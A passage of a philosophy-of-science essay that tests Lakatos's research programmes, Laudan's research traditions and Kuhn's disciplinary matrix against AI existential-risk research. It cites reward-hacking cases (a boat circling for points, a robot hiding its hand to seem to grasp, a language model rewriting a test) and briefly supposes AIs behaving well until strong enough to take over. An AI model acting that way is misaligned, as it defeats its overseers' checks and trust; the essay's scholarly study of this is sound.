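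This is no objection to the argument as Cappelen and colleagues use it, because they want to estimate the probability of doom, and breaking a claim into parts is a good way to do that. They treat the four survival stories as layers of protection and ask how likely each is to fail if the earlier ones have failed. Someone who answered 60% every time would put the probability of doom at $0.6^4$, or about 13%. But as a hard core, the two premises have the same weakness as the bare conclusion, because they don't specify what to investigate. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave open whether AI would destroy humanity with weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment. Their practical advice comes from the survival stories, so three proponents could accept both premises and have no work in common. People who hope for a ban should be ready to exploit accidents, those who hope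 for alignment should create conditions in which AIs are content to live alongside us, and those who rely on oversight should work hard on monitoring.

Deliberate misuse raises the same difficulty. Cappelen and colleagues admit that it is hard to classify a case where a modest AI gives an already dangerous terrorist group the last bit of help it needs. They suggest one might say that something other than AI destroyed humanity. If the system were more powerful, one could call the case a failure of alignment, since the AI ends up with a destructive goal. "Alignment" would then cover systems that act against their owners' wishes as well as systems that carry them out, and research that prevents the first kind of failure might make the second easier.

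### A smaller programme about misaligned agents

A defender of unity can give up on covering everything and say that the real research programme concerns AI systems with goals of their own. Lakatos's concept seems to me to fit most naturally here, and Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, carefully states such a core before attacking it. On this account, superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, and if they are, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, either because they destroy humanity rapidly or because they gradually gain control of resources.

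These claims meet the three requirements fairly well. Opponents reject at least one of them, and each gives researchers something to look for. Grace describes what the world would look like if the case had a particular gap. If the pressure towards goal-directedness is weak, for example, training will never unexpectedly produce an agent, and nobody will see incoherent AIs making themselves more coherent. Researchers can check such predictions long before any catastrophe. The core also leaves open the speed of the takeover and the number of systems, so single-system takeover and influence-seeking AIs can be rival theories within one programme.

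The hard core is weakened by an ambiguity in the word "goal-directed". In the strict sense, a goal-directed system always does whatever maximises some fixed measure of how good outcomes are, which gives it a reason to control almost anything that could help. This is the sense that makes most goals dangerous. But Grace points out that businesses may want something much milder, such as software that behaves like a person trying to make Walmart profitable and never considers taking over the world. The claim that AI systems will be goal-directed is easier to believe in the mild sense, while the claim that most goals are dangerous is easier to believe in the strict sense, so defenders of the hard core have to say which sense they mean.

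Restricting the programme in this way excludes AI-worsened war and deliberate misuse, a large part of what safety and governance researchers reported fearing in the 2020 survey. Drift towards easy-to-measure goals also fits awkwardly. Grace imagines a world full of AIs that mildly pursue profits, election victories and smooth traffic, and offers it as one in which the basic case has failed. Someone worried about drift could see the same world as the start of the problem.

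### Sub-programmes under a thin core

The other way to keep the field unified is to nest its research programmes. Each scenario, or group of similar scenarios, would have its own detailed hard core, and all of them would share a thin one, such as "advanced AI could decide humanity's future, and we are not ready for it".

Lakatos allowed for something like nesting smaller research programmes within a larger one. He wrote that even science as a whole can be regarded as a huge research programme, guided by Popper's rule that scientists should devise conjectures with more empirical content than their predecessors. He immediately added that he mainly had particular programmes in mind, such as the Cartesian one. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) concludes that, for Lakatos, this huge programme has no hard core. It defends a rival view on which natural science as a whole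 does have something like one, so nesting need not be empty. But the larger programme's central claim would have to guide the choice of theories within it, and "we are not ready" rules out hardly any account of how AI could go wrong.

Sub-programmes that share only a thin core also can't share credit for successful predictions. Lakatos knew his definition of progress had a loophole, which he called the tacking paradox. A theory predicts more once an unrelated hypothesis is added to it, so the addition may count as progress. If a proponent attaches "terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen" to a theory of single-system takeover, and terrorists then do it, the combined theory has made a successful prediction, but the takeover half contributed nothing. To close the loophole, Lakatos required the new claim to be connected to the old one by more than the word "and", and two scenarios that share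 only a thin core don't have that connection.

Nesting therefore means appraising the sub-programmes instead of the programme at the top. The predictions come from the sub-programmes, which can be progressive or degenerating, while the top programme is little more than a name for the collection. A defender who accepts this has conceded most of the critic's point.

Another reply is that the field is young. Lakatos noted that a hard core develops slowly, through trial and error, so proponents may yet converge on one. But this would show only that the field may become a programme, which is no reason to pool the evidence for the five scenarios now.

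### A verdict on AGI research

*The AGI Mirage* (Longmire, 2026) skips these questions and appraises work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single field. AGI roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Longmire wrote the post for LessWrong, a forum where many proponents publish, and disclosed that AI systems had helped with the drafting. The forum rejected it automatically. The post carries little authority, but it applies Lakatos step by step, which makes its mistakes easy to find.

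Longmire argues that AGI research is degenerating because its supporters keep changing the definition of AGI, each time to one that demands less. Before 2020, AGI meant human-level ability across cognitive domains, with the Turing test as the benchmark. When language models began to pass informal versions of the test, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed graded levels of AGI, which Longmire accepts as a progressive change. In 2024 models did well on existing benchmarks but, according to the studies Longmire cites, most business projects using AI failed. Longmire dates OpenAI's definition of AGI, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, to after this point and traces it to a contract with Microsoft. However, OpenAI's charter had already defined AGI that way in 2018. In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, Chen and colleagues argued that AGI had already arrived, using a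 definition that left out understanding, embodiment and autonomy.

The definitions vary. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that some people argue that AGI is already here and others that it is decades away, often from overlapping evidence. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, agrees with Longmire that Chen and colleagues changed what the term had historically meant. But Longmire's sequence runs through a research laboratory, a company's contract with Microsoft, a venture capital firm and a group of academics, and Longmire never shows that any of them was defending a position the others had taken. If they belong to different programmes, the sequence shows that they disagree, not that any of them retreated.

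Toner offers a less damning explanation in *The term AGI is almost useless*. If AI had improved smoothly, a system might have met all the common definitions of AGI at about the same time. Progress has instead been jagged, with systems far better at some tasks than at others, so a system can meet some definitions and not others. People who never changed their definition would now disagree about whether AGI exists.

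Longmire also gives hard cores for AGI sceptics and for Longmire's own theory, but not for the programme Longmire attacks. Without one, nobody can tell which claim the changes of definition protected. People who replaced the definition of AGI left the programme if that definition was part of the core, but if it was part of the protective belt, some other claim must be the core.

One candidate for the hard core is the claim that more computing power and data will keep producing more capable systems. Choosing it changes the verdict, partly because of Longmire's own evidence. Longmire concedes that scaling led to genuine surprises, including models that learn from examples in a prompt and models that use tools, but plays down success on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1 as brute force at about $20,000 a task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a 98% score by Google's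 Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a task. That result could count as progress for a programme about scaling, however AGI is defined.

Longmire's rival theory holds that current systems can only recombine what they have learned. The post lists five predictions and generously marks them all as confirmed. One is that definitions of AGI will keep getting weaker, but the evidence given is the same history that Longmire used to diagnose the problem. This prediction doesn't support the theory by Lakatos's standard, because Longmire already knew that history.

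The post ends by extending the verdict to AI safety. Longmire claims that fear of existential risk does not follow from "very capable software" and depends on an implicit assumption that AI systems have, or will have, something like understanding, goals or agency. This reasonably challenges the programme on misaligned agents, which does assume goals. It does not apply to war made worse by AI or to deliberate misuse, because a government or a terrorist group can supply the goals itself and needs only the software.

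## Laudan's research traditions

No hard core covers all five scenarios, but a field may not need one. Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, thought that even physics lacked the kind of hard core Lakatos required. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) he proposed a looser unit of appraisal, the research tradition, whose members may disagree about central claims and gradually replace them.

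A research tradition consists of commitments about what exists and how to study it. *Scientific Rationality and Progress* (Moser, 1991) quotes Laudan's summary, "a set of ontological and methodological do's and don'ts". The "theory" of evolution is a tradition, a family of theories that share such commitments, whereas Einstein's account of the photoelectric effect is a single theory. A tradition's theories make predictions but the tradition itself does not, so no experiment can test it directly.

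Theories within a research tradition can contradict one another. Gholson and Barker (1985), in *Kuhn, Lakatos, and Laudan*, give an example from the second quarter of the 19th century, when physicists thought light was a wave in an elastic solid called the aether. They had to explain how the aether inside glass differed from the aether outside it. Some held that its density was the same everywhere and its elasticity varied, while others held the reverse. Both groups agreed on what light was and borrowed their methods from the mechanics of solids.

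A tradition's central claims can also change. Gholson and Barker point out that nobody has found a core principle that Copernicus, Kepler, Galileo and Newton all accepted, although the four were plainly developing one body of ideas. Copernicus shared some principles with Kepler and others with Galileo. Lakatos's requirement of a fixed core would put them in separate research programmes. Laudan could put them in one tradition, because he held that members may change any element as long as they keep some continuity with earlier work.

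A theory can even move from one research tradition to another. In 1824 Sadi Carnot explained heat engines by treating heat as a fluid that does work when it flows from a hot place to a cold one, much as water does when it falls. According to the NYU slides, the tradition that took heat to be the motion of particles later absorbed his theory.

### How to score a theory

Laudan thought the aim of science is to solve problems. Empirical problems are about the world, such as why heavy bodies fall. A theory solves one if, together with the facts of the case, it entails at least a roughly correct description of what people observe. A problem that a theory hasn't solved counts against it, as an anomaly, only if a rival theory has solved it. An anomaly in this sense need not contradict the theory.

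Conceptual problems are faults in a theory itself. It may be inconsistent, circular or vague, or it may fit badly with some other well-founded theory. A theory's effectiveness is the weighted total of what it solves, less its anomalies and conceptual problems:

$$E=\sum_i s_i-\sum_j a_j-\sum_k c_k$$

Here each $s_i$ is the weight of an empirical problem the theory solves, each $a_j$ the weight of an anomaly and each $c_k$ the weight of a conceptual problem. General problems weigh more than narrow ones, and an anomaly's weight increases with age. A tradition's adequacy is measured by the effectiveness of its latest theories, and the tradition progresses if that effectiveness rises.

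Unlike Lakatos, Laudan gave no extra credit for prediction. A proponent who explained an AI accident after it happened would get as much credit as one who had predicted it. Moser objects that this makes any patch rational if it raises the score, at the expense of simplicity. Laudan could answer that a clumsy patch often creates conceptual problems, which lower the score again, but a neat explanation after the fact would still get full credit.

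His critics also objected to how much he counted as a conceptual problem. On his account, conflict with a philosophy or even a political ideology could count against a scientific theory, provided people had good reason to hold the ideology. Krips (1980), in *Some Problems for "Progress and Its Problems"*, disputes this, and also denies that Laudan was the first to notice anomalies that don't refute a theory. Koertge (1981), in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, objects that if Laudan were right, it would have been rational to mark down the theories of Galileo, Darwin and Mendel for conflicting with well-entrenched ideologies.

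Koertge commented on the book at the 1978 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association. Laudan replied in *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981) that such doctrines count only to the extent that experience supports them. With that restriction, the idea seems reasonable. For example, an investor's faith that new technology always does more good than harm would not be a conceptual problem for AI risk unless the investor had evidence for it.

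### Why fast progress justifies work but not belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality*, Laudan held that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is solving them fastest. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, while pursuing a tradition means working on it, whether or not one believes it.

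Suppose an old tradition has an effectiveness of 40 and gains one point a year, while a new one has 5 and gains four a year. Laudan would accept the old one and approve of scientists who work on the new one. If both rates held, the new tradition would catch up in about 12 years (from $5+4t=40+t$). But it may have solved the easy problems first and be about to stall, and accepting it now would give it credit for problems it hasn't solved.

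Laudan applied this distinction even to theories that were later accepted. He thought it was rational to work on Copernicus's theory in the 16th century but unreasonable to accept it, and he said much the same about Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s. Robert Westman, another of the 1978 commentators, complained that Laudan would have to rate the Jesuits who opposed Copernicus above the early Copernicans. Laudan agreed that he probably would. Whether it is rational to accept a theory depends on the evidence available at the time, and the evidence for Copernicus came later.

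A burst of good research on AI risk could therefore justify a grant or a career without making any of the five scenarios credible.

Laudan's rule for pursuit is harder to apply to a young field. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rule with particular attention to cognitive science, at a time when people were debating whether it was rational to pursue that field at all. A new field's record is too short to give a reliable rate of progress. If the field goes from one solved problem to two, its total has doubled, but a single retraction would cancel the gain. When the field first starts, it has no rate of progress at all. As Moser quotes it, Laudan's rule is only that it is always rational to pursue the tradition that is progressing fastest, so it doesn't forbid pursuing others. That is a fair defence of the rule, but it leaves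 people in a young field without advice.

The rule also ignores the usual reason for working on AI risk, which is how much is at stake. Laudan went further in his 1981 reply. He listed "pursuing a new line of research" among cognitive acts, and held that it is cognitively irrational to perform such acts for anything other than cognitive goals, such as understanding. Preventing human extinction is not a cognitive goal, so his view, taken literally, implies that everyone who studies AI to avert a catastrophe is acting in a cognitively irrational way, as are most cancer researchers.

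Mellor (1981) draws a better distinction in *Some Problems about Solving Problems*. He says that we look for the cause of cancer because we want to cure it, but that how much we care about a question has little to do with how good an answer is. A proponent can therefore choose a subject because of the stakes, but the stakes aren't evidence that single-system takeover will happen.

### A trial on physics and psychology

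Gholson and Barker's comparison is a useful precedent because it tests the models of Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan on real fields. Much of it concerns the psychology of learning between about 1930 and 1970. Conditioning theorists held that animals learn by strengthening links between particular stimuli and responses, whereas cognitive theorists held that animals learn by testing hypotheses or grasping relations.

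In one experiment, an animal learned to choose a 15 cm circle over a 10 cm one. When then offered circles of 15 and 20 cm, it nearly always chose the 20 cm circle, as if it had learned to choose the larger. This was a problem for conditioning theorists, who expected it to stick with the circle that had earned the reward. In 1937 Kenneth Spence showed that conditioning theory could explain the choice if responses spread to similar stimuli. His version also predicted that the preference for the larger circle would disappear if the new pair was 20 and 25 cm. The rival gestalt theory predicted that the preference would remain. Experiments favoured Spence's account, although later analyses found only broad support for his predictions.

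Lakatos's model fits this episode well, since Spence repaired his theory and made a new prediction that came true. It also fits the revival of the cognitive programme around 1960, after some twenty years of degeneration. But conditioning theorists did much of the reviving, and they changed their core commitments as they did so, which Lakatos's model does not allow for. They had assumed that learning is gradual, but several came to think that it happens all at once, and leading figures eventually left for the cognitive programme. Gholson and Barker also describe theorists of children's learning who gave up only part of the core. They stopped trying to explain all learning by conditioning, and accepted that older children and adults learn by testing hypotheses.

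Conceptual problems also led researchers to change theories in ways that Lakatos's model misses. Frank Restle, a leading conditioning theorist, recalled that his theory predicted many experimental results but that its equations were almost impossible to work with. When he presented a complicated revision in 1957, a colleague asked whether he was trying to win a prize for the year's most complicated model. Restle later switched to a simpler theory based on hypotheses.

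James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light yielded successful new predictions from the 1860s, but it gained few supporters until Heinrich Hertz detected radio waves in 1887. Gholson and Barker attribute the delay to Maxwell's idea of force, which, unlike Newton's, acted along curved lines and in the space between objects.

They conclude that Laudan's model fits best. Their evidence is weaker than a proper test, because they chose the episodes to illustrate each model's strengths and weaknesses, and Laudan commented on a draft. They also acknowledge that they are attacking a popular version of Kuhn, parts of which Kuhn had rejected. But they show that details of a field's history can support one model over another.

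They read Lakatos as allowing only a chain of theories in a programme, each replacing the one before. On that strict reading, even a programme about misaligned agents could not contain single-system takeover and influence-seeking AIs as competing theories at the same time. A research tradition could contain both, as the aether tradition contained two accounts of glass.

### The commitments of an AI risk tradition

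A tradition broad enough for all five scenarios might have these commitments.

- AI systems, singly or together, can come to affect who holds power and whether civilisation survives.
- The result depends on the goals that direct those systems, whether human or artificial, and on the institutions around them.
- Researchers should work out routes to catastrophe in advance, because they can't count on studying one afterwards.
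- Experiments and small failures today are evidence about larger failures later.

The first two are about what exists and the others are about method. They are vague, but they direct research. Someone who accepts them has a reason to look for accidents that could grow as the system becomes more powerful, and would not be satisfied with a record of profits so far.

The tradition would get credit for explaining some empirical problems. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and instead of finishing the race it went round in circles hitting the same targets for points. The theory that training produces whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not the designers intended it, explains this. Another problem is why companies that warn about AI keep building it. Competition is one explanation, but sceptics explain it by saying the warnings are advertising.

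AI has improved over many years and at several competing companies. This record is an anomaly for theories that include a sudden jump, because they don't explain it and theories of gradual improvement do. It doesn't contradict sudden-jump theories, since the jump could still come.

The tradition has conceptual problems too. Grace pointed out that "goal-directed" is ambiguous, and the sudden jump fits badly with economic history, in which factories took decades to reorganise around electric power.

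If proponents became convinced that no jump is coming, single-system takeover, as usually described, would lose a necessary premise, but the other four scenarios do not require one. Even proponents who had treated the jump as central could give it up and remain in the tradition, because none of the four commitments above depends on it.

Proponents who drop the jump would shed the anomaly and the conflict with economic history. They would also lose their explanation of why people wouldn't notice the danger and correct it in time, and a slower scenario needs another one. Perhaps the AIs behave well until they are strong enough to stop doing so, or perhaps society comes to depend on them too heavily to switch them off. Laudan allowed a new theory to lose some of the old one's successes if it did better on balance, but proponents should still admit this loss.

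If a tradition can survive the loss of a central claim, what makes it the same tradition? Moser notes that Laudan allowed a tradition to have contradictory formulations, but also said that scientists who break with its ontology have left it. Gholson and Barker's account suggests that a tradition has definite commitments at any one time that set it apart from others, but needs only continuity from one stage to the next to remain the same tradition over time.

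Laudan's account works for the aether theorists, who agreed that there was an aether but disagreed about its density. Over longer periods it counts too much as part of one tradition. Small steps could lead from single-system takeover to influence-seeking AIs, then to drift towards easy-to-measure goals, and from there to ordinary complaints about exam targets and hospital waiting lists. No single step would clearly take anyone outside the tradition, but criticising exam targets does not make someone a proponent of it. Some scenarios may also belong to another tradition, as Carnot's theory came to. A scholar of nuclear deterrence can treat AI-worsened war as one more way for deterrence to fail, without drawing on AI safety research.

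### Solved problems before the event

Laudan's standard is awkward for a field whose main subject is an event that hasn't happened. In his reply to the commentators, he credited a theory only with the "already observed states of affairs" that it entails. Nobody has observed people failing to stop a dangerous AI in time, so explaining why they would fail does not yet count as solving an empirical problem. A theory can get credit for explaining things that have already happened, such as the boat example.

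A tradition can also improve its score by removing conceptual problems, which Laudan thought was a central part of scientific progress. This suits a field in which so much of the work is argument, but oddly, it also lets a tradition make rapid progress while explaining nothing that anyone has observed. If a tradition has no solved empirical problems and ten conceptual problems of equal weight, and its members remove all ten in five years, its effectiveness rises from −10 to 0. That is two points a year, possibly faster than any rival. Laudan's rule for pursuit would recommend this tradition but his rule for acceptance would not, which is one more reason to keep the two rules separate.

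A second gap, which Laudan admitted, is that his definition has no statistical version. It requires a theory to entail what it explains, but claims about AI risk are mostly about what is likely. "Training often rewards unintended behaviour" does not entail that a particular boat will go round in circles, so by the strict definition even this example is not quite a solved problem.

Solved problems are also hard to count. Koertge asked how anyone could count them when every theory solves infinitely many. Laudan answered that only observed problems count, and people have observed only finitely many things. But even a finite set of observations can be divided into problems in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "the problem of the planets", which could be one problem or eight. Similarly, if fifty language models cheat on the same test, a proponent could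 claim fifty solved problems where a sceptic would allow only one. Laudan conceded that he lacked clear criteria for telling problems apart and for weighting them.

Moser thinks Laudan's account has a more basic problem, which is that it is circular. Laudan defined rational choice in terms of progress, and progress in terms of the number of adequately solved problems. But he also said that the standards of the time determine which solutions are adequate, and those are already standards of rationality.

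Laudan's 1981 paper, published ten years before Moser's, offers a way around this difficulty. Under its definition, a theory solves a problem if it entails a description of the problem, so nobody has to judge first whether the solution is good. But this makes solutions very easy to produce. Koertge imagines a madhouse in which one inmate wonders why he is Napoleon. Another explains that the first inmate is the greatest person who ever lived, and that Napoleon was too. This counts as a solution in the madhouse, where an explanation only has to have a suitable logical form and please the inmate.

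Laudan protested that he had never said all standards were equally good, and he held that scientists should use the best methodology available. That rules out the madhouse case, but it brings back a standard of good reasoning that doesn't come from counting solved problems. I think Laudan can avoid this circularity only by giving up the claim that progress explains rationality. A more modest version, in which we first apply ordinary standards of evidence and then count solved problems, would still be usable. For AI risk, those standards should come from outside the tradition so that its proponents do not judge their own work.

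Mellor's main objection is that Laudan leaves out truth. Laudan held that a theory can solve a problem whether or not it is true. Mellor asks why, in that case, we shouldn't explain falling bodies by springs that connect them to the Earth. Laudan replied that theories are true or false, but that nobody can tell which. He thought it irrational to aim at something we couldn't recognise if we reached it.

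Mellor's side of the argument matters more for a decision about AI. A government considering restrictions wants to know how likely a catastrophe is, and a score for solved problems doesn't give it that probability. Mellor also argues that scientists and engineers can't rely on a theory for explanations while rejecting it as a guide to action. He makes an exception for theories in the early stages of construction, which people test and speculate about without yet believing. Most accounts of the five scenarios are at that stage, so Mellor would have little reason to object to people pursuing them, but he would object if those people asked for large sacrifices based on a theory they did not believe.

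### The three tests

Laudan's account does worst at separating proponents from opponents, because it describes a field of inquiry. Theories in one tradition may contradict each other, so a sceptic who studies the same routes to catastrophe by the same methods is also a member. David Thorstad, who argues against runaway growth in machine intelligence, would be in the same tradition as the people he criticises. Adding the commitment that catastrophe is likely enough to act on would exclude him, but that commitment is again just the conclusion.

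Laudan's account does much better at explaining what happens when an argument weakens. Proponents can replace a premise, even a central one, and continue recognisably the same work. They then have to compare the solved problems they have lost with the difficulties they have removed. The account's weakness is that Laudan set no limit on how often proponents may replace premises.

Laudan's account is clear about how evidence bears on a single theory but vague about how it bears on a tradition. Koertge quotes his condition that a theory must function "significantly" in deriving what it explains. So if terrorists used AI to make a pathogen, the event would support only the theory of deliberate misuse, much as Lakatos's answer to the tacking paradox requires. The tradition's standing would also rise, which could be a reason to fund more work on every scenario, including takeover, but not to believe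 in takeover. Laudan never supplied the weights for different problems that would determine how far the tradition's standing would rise.

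## Kuhn's disciplinary matrix and the claim that the field has no paradigm yet

Lakatos and Laudan both start from claims and ask who works with them. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, came to think it was better to start with people. He advised first finding a group of researchers who have had the same training, read the same literature and judge one another's work, and then asking what they share.

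In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for whatever the members of a scientific community share, though one sympathetic reader found that he used the word in at least 22 ways. The definition was also circular, since he defined a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm. In a 1969 postscript he removed the circularity by identifying the community first, and he separated two meanings of the word. A disciplinary matrix is everything the members share that explains why they communicate easily and mostly agree in their professional judgements. An exemplar is a concrete solved problem from which they learn how to treat new ones. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, quotes Kuhn's later complaint that he had ended up using "paradigm" for "the whole bloody tradition".

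The matrix has four main parts.

- Symbolic generalisations are formulas or sentences that members use without dispute, such as $f=ma$ or "action equals reaction". They give members a place to apply mathematics. Many are partly laws and partly definitions of their own terms.
- Models range from beliefs about what exists (heat is the motion of particles) to useful comparisons (gas molecules behave like tiny billiard balls). They help to determine what members accept as an explanation.
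- Values include accurate prediction, simplicity and consistency. Members can share a value and still apply it differently.
- Exemplars are the problems that students solve in laboratories and at the ends of textbook chapters, plus some of the solutions they later read in journals.

Exemplars are the part Kuhn thought most original and least understood. He called $f=ma$ a sketch of a law, because it takes a new form in each problem. For a falling body, and for a pendulum of length $l$, it becomes

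$$mg=m\frac{d^2s}{dt^2}, \qquad mg\sin\theta=-ml\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}$$

Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but couldn't do the problems at the end. They overcome this by seeing how a new problem resembles one they have already solved. Researchers solve problems the same way. Huygens worked out how a solid body swings by imagining it as many of Galileo's simple pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli then found how fast water leaves a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum.

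### Finding the community first

A subject need not have a community of its own. According to Kuhn, the theory of matter belonged to no single group until about 1920. Many groups of specialists used it as a tool, choosing different versions and criticising each other's choices. "AI existential risk" could be a subject of this sort.

The best evidence on where the boundaries lie comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They studied how far AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who study fairness, accountability and the harm that existing systems do. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They classed papers with only safety terms as pure safety, those with only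 ethics terms as pure ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked those who had written together.

In one study, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 50%.

The mixed authors complicate this result. They make up 51% of the network and are the likeliest people to connect the two sides, but the published percentages fit together as if there were no such authors. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that the figure for ethics is 68.2%. Let $s$ and $e$ be the numbers of collaborations within safety and within ethics, and $x$ the number between them:

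$$\frac{s}{s+x}=0.735,\quad \frac{e}{e+x}=0.682 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{s+e}{s+e+x}\approx 0.831$$

They give 83.1% as the overall figure, so they seem either to have left out collaborations with mixed authors or to have assigned each mixed author to a side. If they left those collaborations out, the figure describes only the specialists.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that contact between the sides depends on a few people is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the network's general shape, in which a few people write with many others. The distances between authors are a better sign of separation, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5%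 when the labels are shuffled.

So the divide between safety and ethics looks real, though less sharp than the headline figure suggests. But the safety side may not be a single community. Kuhn expected the smallest scientific communities to have about a hundred members, sometimes far fewer, so 1,233 safety specialists could easily form a dozen communities. Some of these specialists may never have worried about extinction, because a paper on making image classifiers robust can count as safety research. Scholars of nuclear strategy or bioterrorism mostly publish outside machine-learning conferences, so the study can't show whether they belong to the same community.

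### What safety researchers share

Technical safety researchers borrow most of their formulas. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) that makes the expected total of its rewards $r_t$ as large as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Safety researchers use this without dispute, but so do the engineers whose systems they worry about. Their more distinctive generalisations are verbal. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Another is instrumental convergence, which most respondents in Field's survey knew only by name, if at all. Kuhn observed that taxonomists manage with few symbolic generalisations, so having few doesn't disqualify a field, but he thought a science usually becomes more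 powerful as it acquires more.

Researchers usually model an AI system as an agent pursuing a goal. Some mean this literally and others treat it as a helpful comparison, and Kuhn allowed for that range. As for values, safety researchers prize methods that find rare but disastrous failures. Roytburg and Miller say the empirical standards of safety and ethics have almost no overlap. Safety researchers attack a system to see how it fails (red-teaming), while ethics researchers audit the system and its social setting for bias.

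The best candidates for exemplars are cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward. One is the boat that circled for points instead of finishing the race. Another is a simulated robot that OpenAI trained in 2017 to grasp an object, using people's judgments of video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. A student who has understood the boat case can see the robot as the same problem, because in both cases the designers rewarded a visible stand-in for what they wanted. She can then recognise the problem again when a language model passes a programming test by rewriting the test.

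But an exemplar in Kuhn's sense includes a solution. OpenAI fixed the robot's training by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth, a solution that doesn't apply to the boat example. Students learn from such cases how to spot a bad reward, but not how to write one that no system can exploit.

Researchers concerned with misuse learn from different cases. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and killed nobody, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. Researchers might then ask which missing skill held a malicious group back, and whether AI could supply it. Those concerned with war might study the night in 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. They might ask what happens when people have only minutes to check a machine's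 warning. Neither case involves a system that games a reward, so someone could know both thoroughly and still not know how to approach the boat example.

Some people know all of these cases, but a few shared members don't make several communities a single one. Kuhn expected able scientists to belong to several at once.

### The debate over "pre-paradigmatic"

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, often call their field "pre-paradigmatic". *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* uses a dictionary definition, by which such a science is at a primitive stage and has no consensus about what it is studying or how to study it. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, which concerns the theory of agents, is slightly more optimistic, describing researchers as lacking agreed concepts, theories and methods but agreeing on a cluster of problems that need them.

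The idea that a field can lack a paradigm comes from Kuhn's original account, which he revised in his 1969 postscript. There he held that even the competing schools of an immature science have paradigms, and that the kind of paradigm changes as the science matures. The new kind identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed. Alignment meets that standard for some problems and not others. A capable student can expect to find a new example of reward hacking, but she has no guarantee of finding a way to rule it out.

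People who want a paradigm for alignment hope that, like most paradigms, it would give students a common stock of problems and methods and let researchers build on each other's results without first arguing about foundations. *Disagreements about Alignment* recommends working deliberately towards consensus on the foundations of different research agendas. Its reason is that alignment doesn't follow the standard scientific method, so researchers may not agree about which agendas could succeed. Conferences on foundations and clearer statements of assumptions might help.

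Others want separate paradigms for what future systems will be like, what people want from them and how to get it. They think this would be safer than either of the two ways they see to fit alignment into a single paradigm. Researchers could study an abstraction such as agency until the solution becomes obvious, but that might take decades they don't have. Or they could settle early on what "AI" and "well-behaved" mean, but they might later find that companies have built something else.

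A more basic complaint is that Kuhn described people who make discoveries, whereas alignment researchers want to build something safe. Engineers often use several approaches side by side, and a design only has to work. *Paradigms and Theory Choice in AI* accordingly approaches Kuhn through the philosophy of design. By contrast, *There is no royal road to alignment* treats making artificial general intelligence safe as science, because in science theory comes first, and treats building it as fast as possible as engineering.

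The work doesn't divide so neatly, since a researcher may explain a failure and repair it in the same project. But Kuhn gives the complaint some support earlier in the book, where he remarks that really pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. A scientific community can leave such problems alone and work on ones it expects to solve, but people who need a safe AI system can't. Alignment could become a mature science in Kuhn's sense, with a steady supply of solved puzzles, while the most advanced systems remained unsafe.

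### Making AI safe and arguing that it is dangerous

This debate is about research on making AI safe, not arguments that AI is dangerous, and a group of people could share the research without sharing the arguments. Kuhn notes that chemists in the first half of the 19th century all used the laws of constant and multiple proportions, which they owed to John Dalton's atomic theory, but disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. In the same way, two researchers can use identical methods to detect reward hacking even if one expects human extinction and the other expects nothing worse than annoying software.

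The difference also bears on a question that shminux (2023) asked LessWrong readers in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*: if the field is pre-paradigmatic, how can so many people be confident that AI will kill everyone, or that it won't? In shminux's deliberate caricature, the pessimists reason that there are many ways to die and only one chance to get it right. That argument relies partly on ignorance about safety, but ignorance supports the conclusion only if AI is dangerous unless somebody makes it safe. The lack of a paradigm can't establish that premise, because there is also no paradigm for aligning harmless machines such as toasters. Support for it has to come from one of the five scenarios, each of which has its own premises.

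### Two views of intelligence

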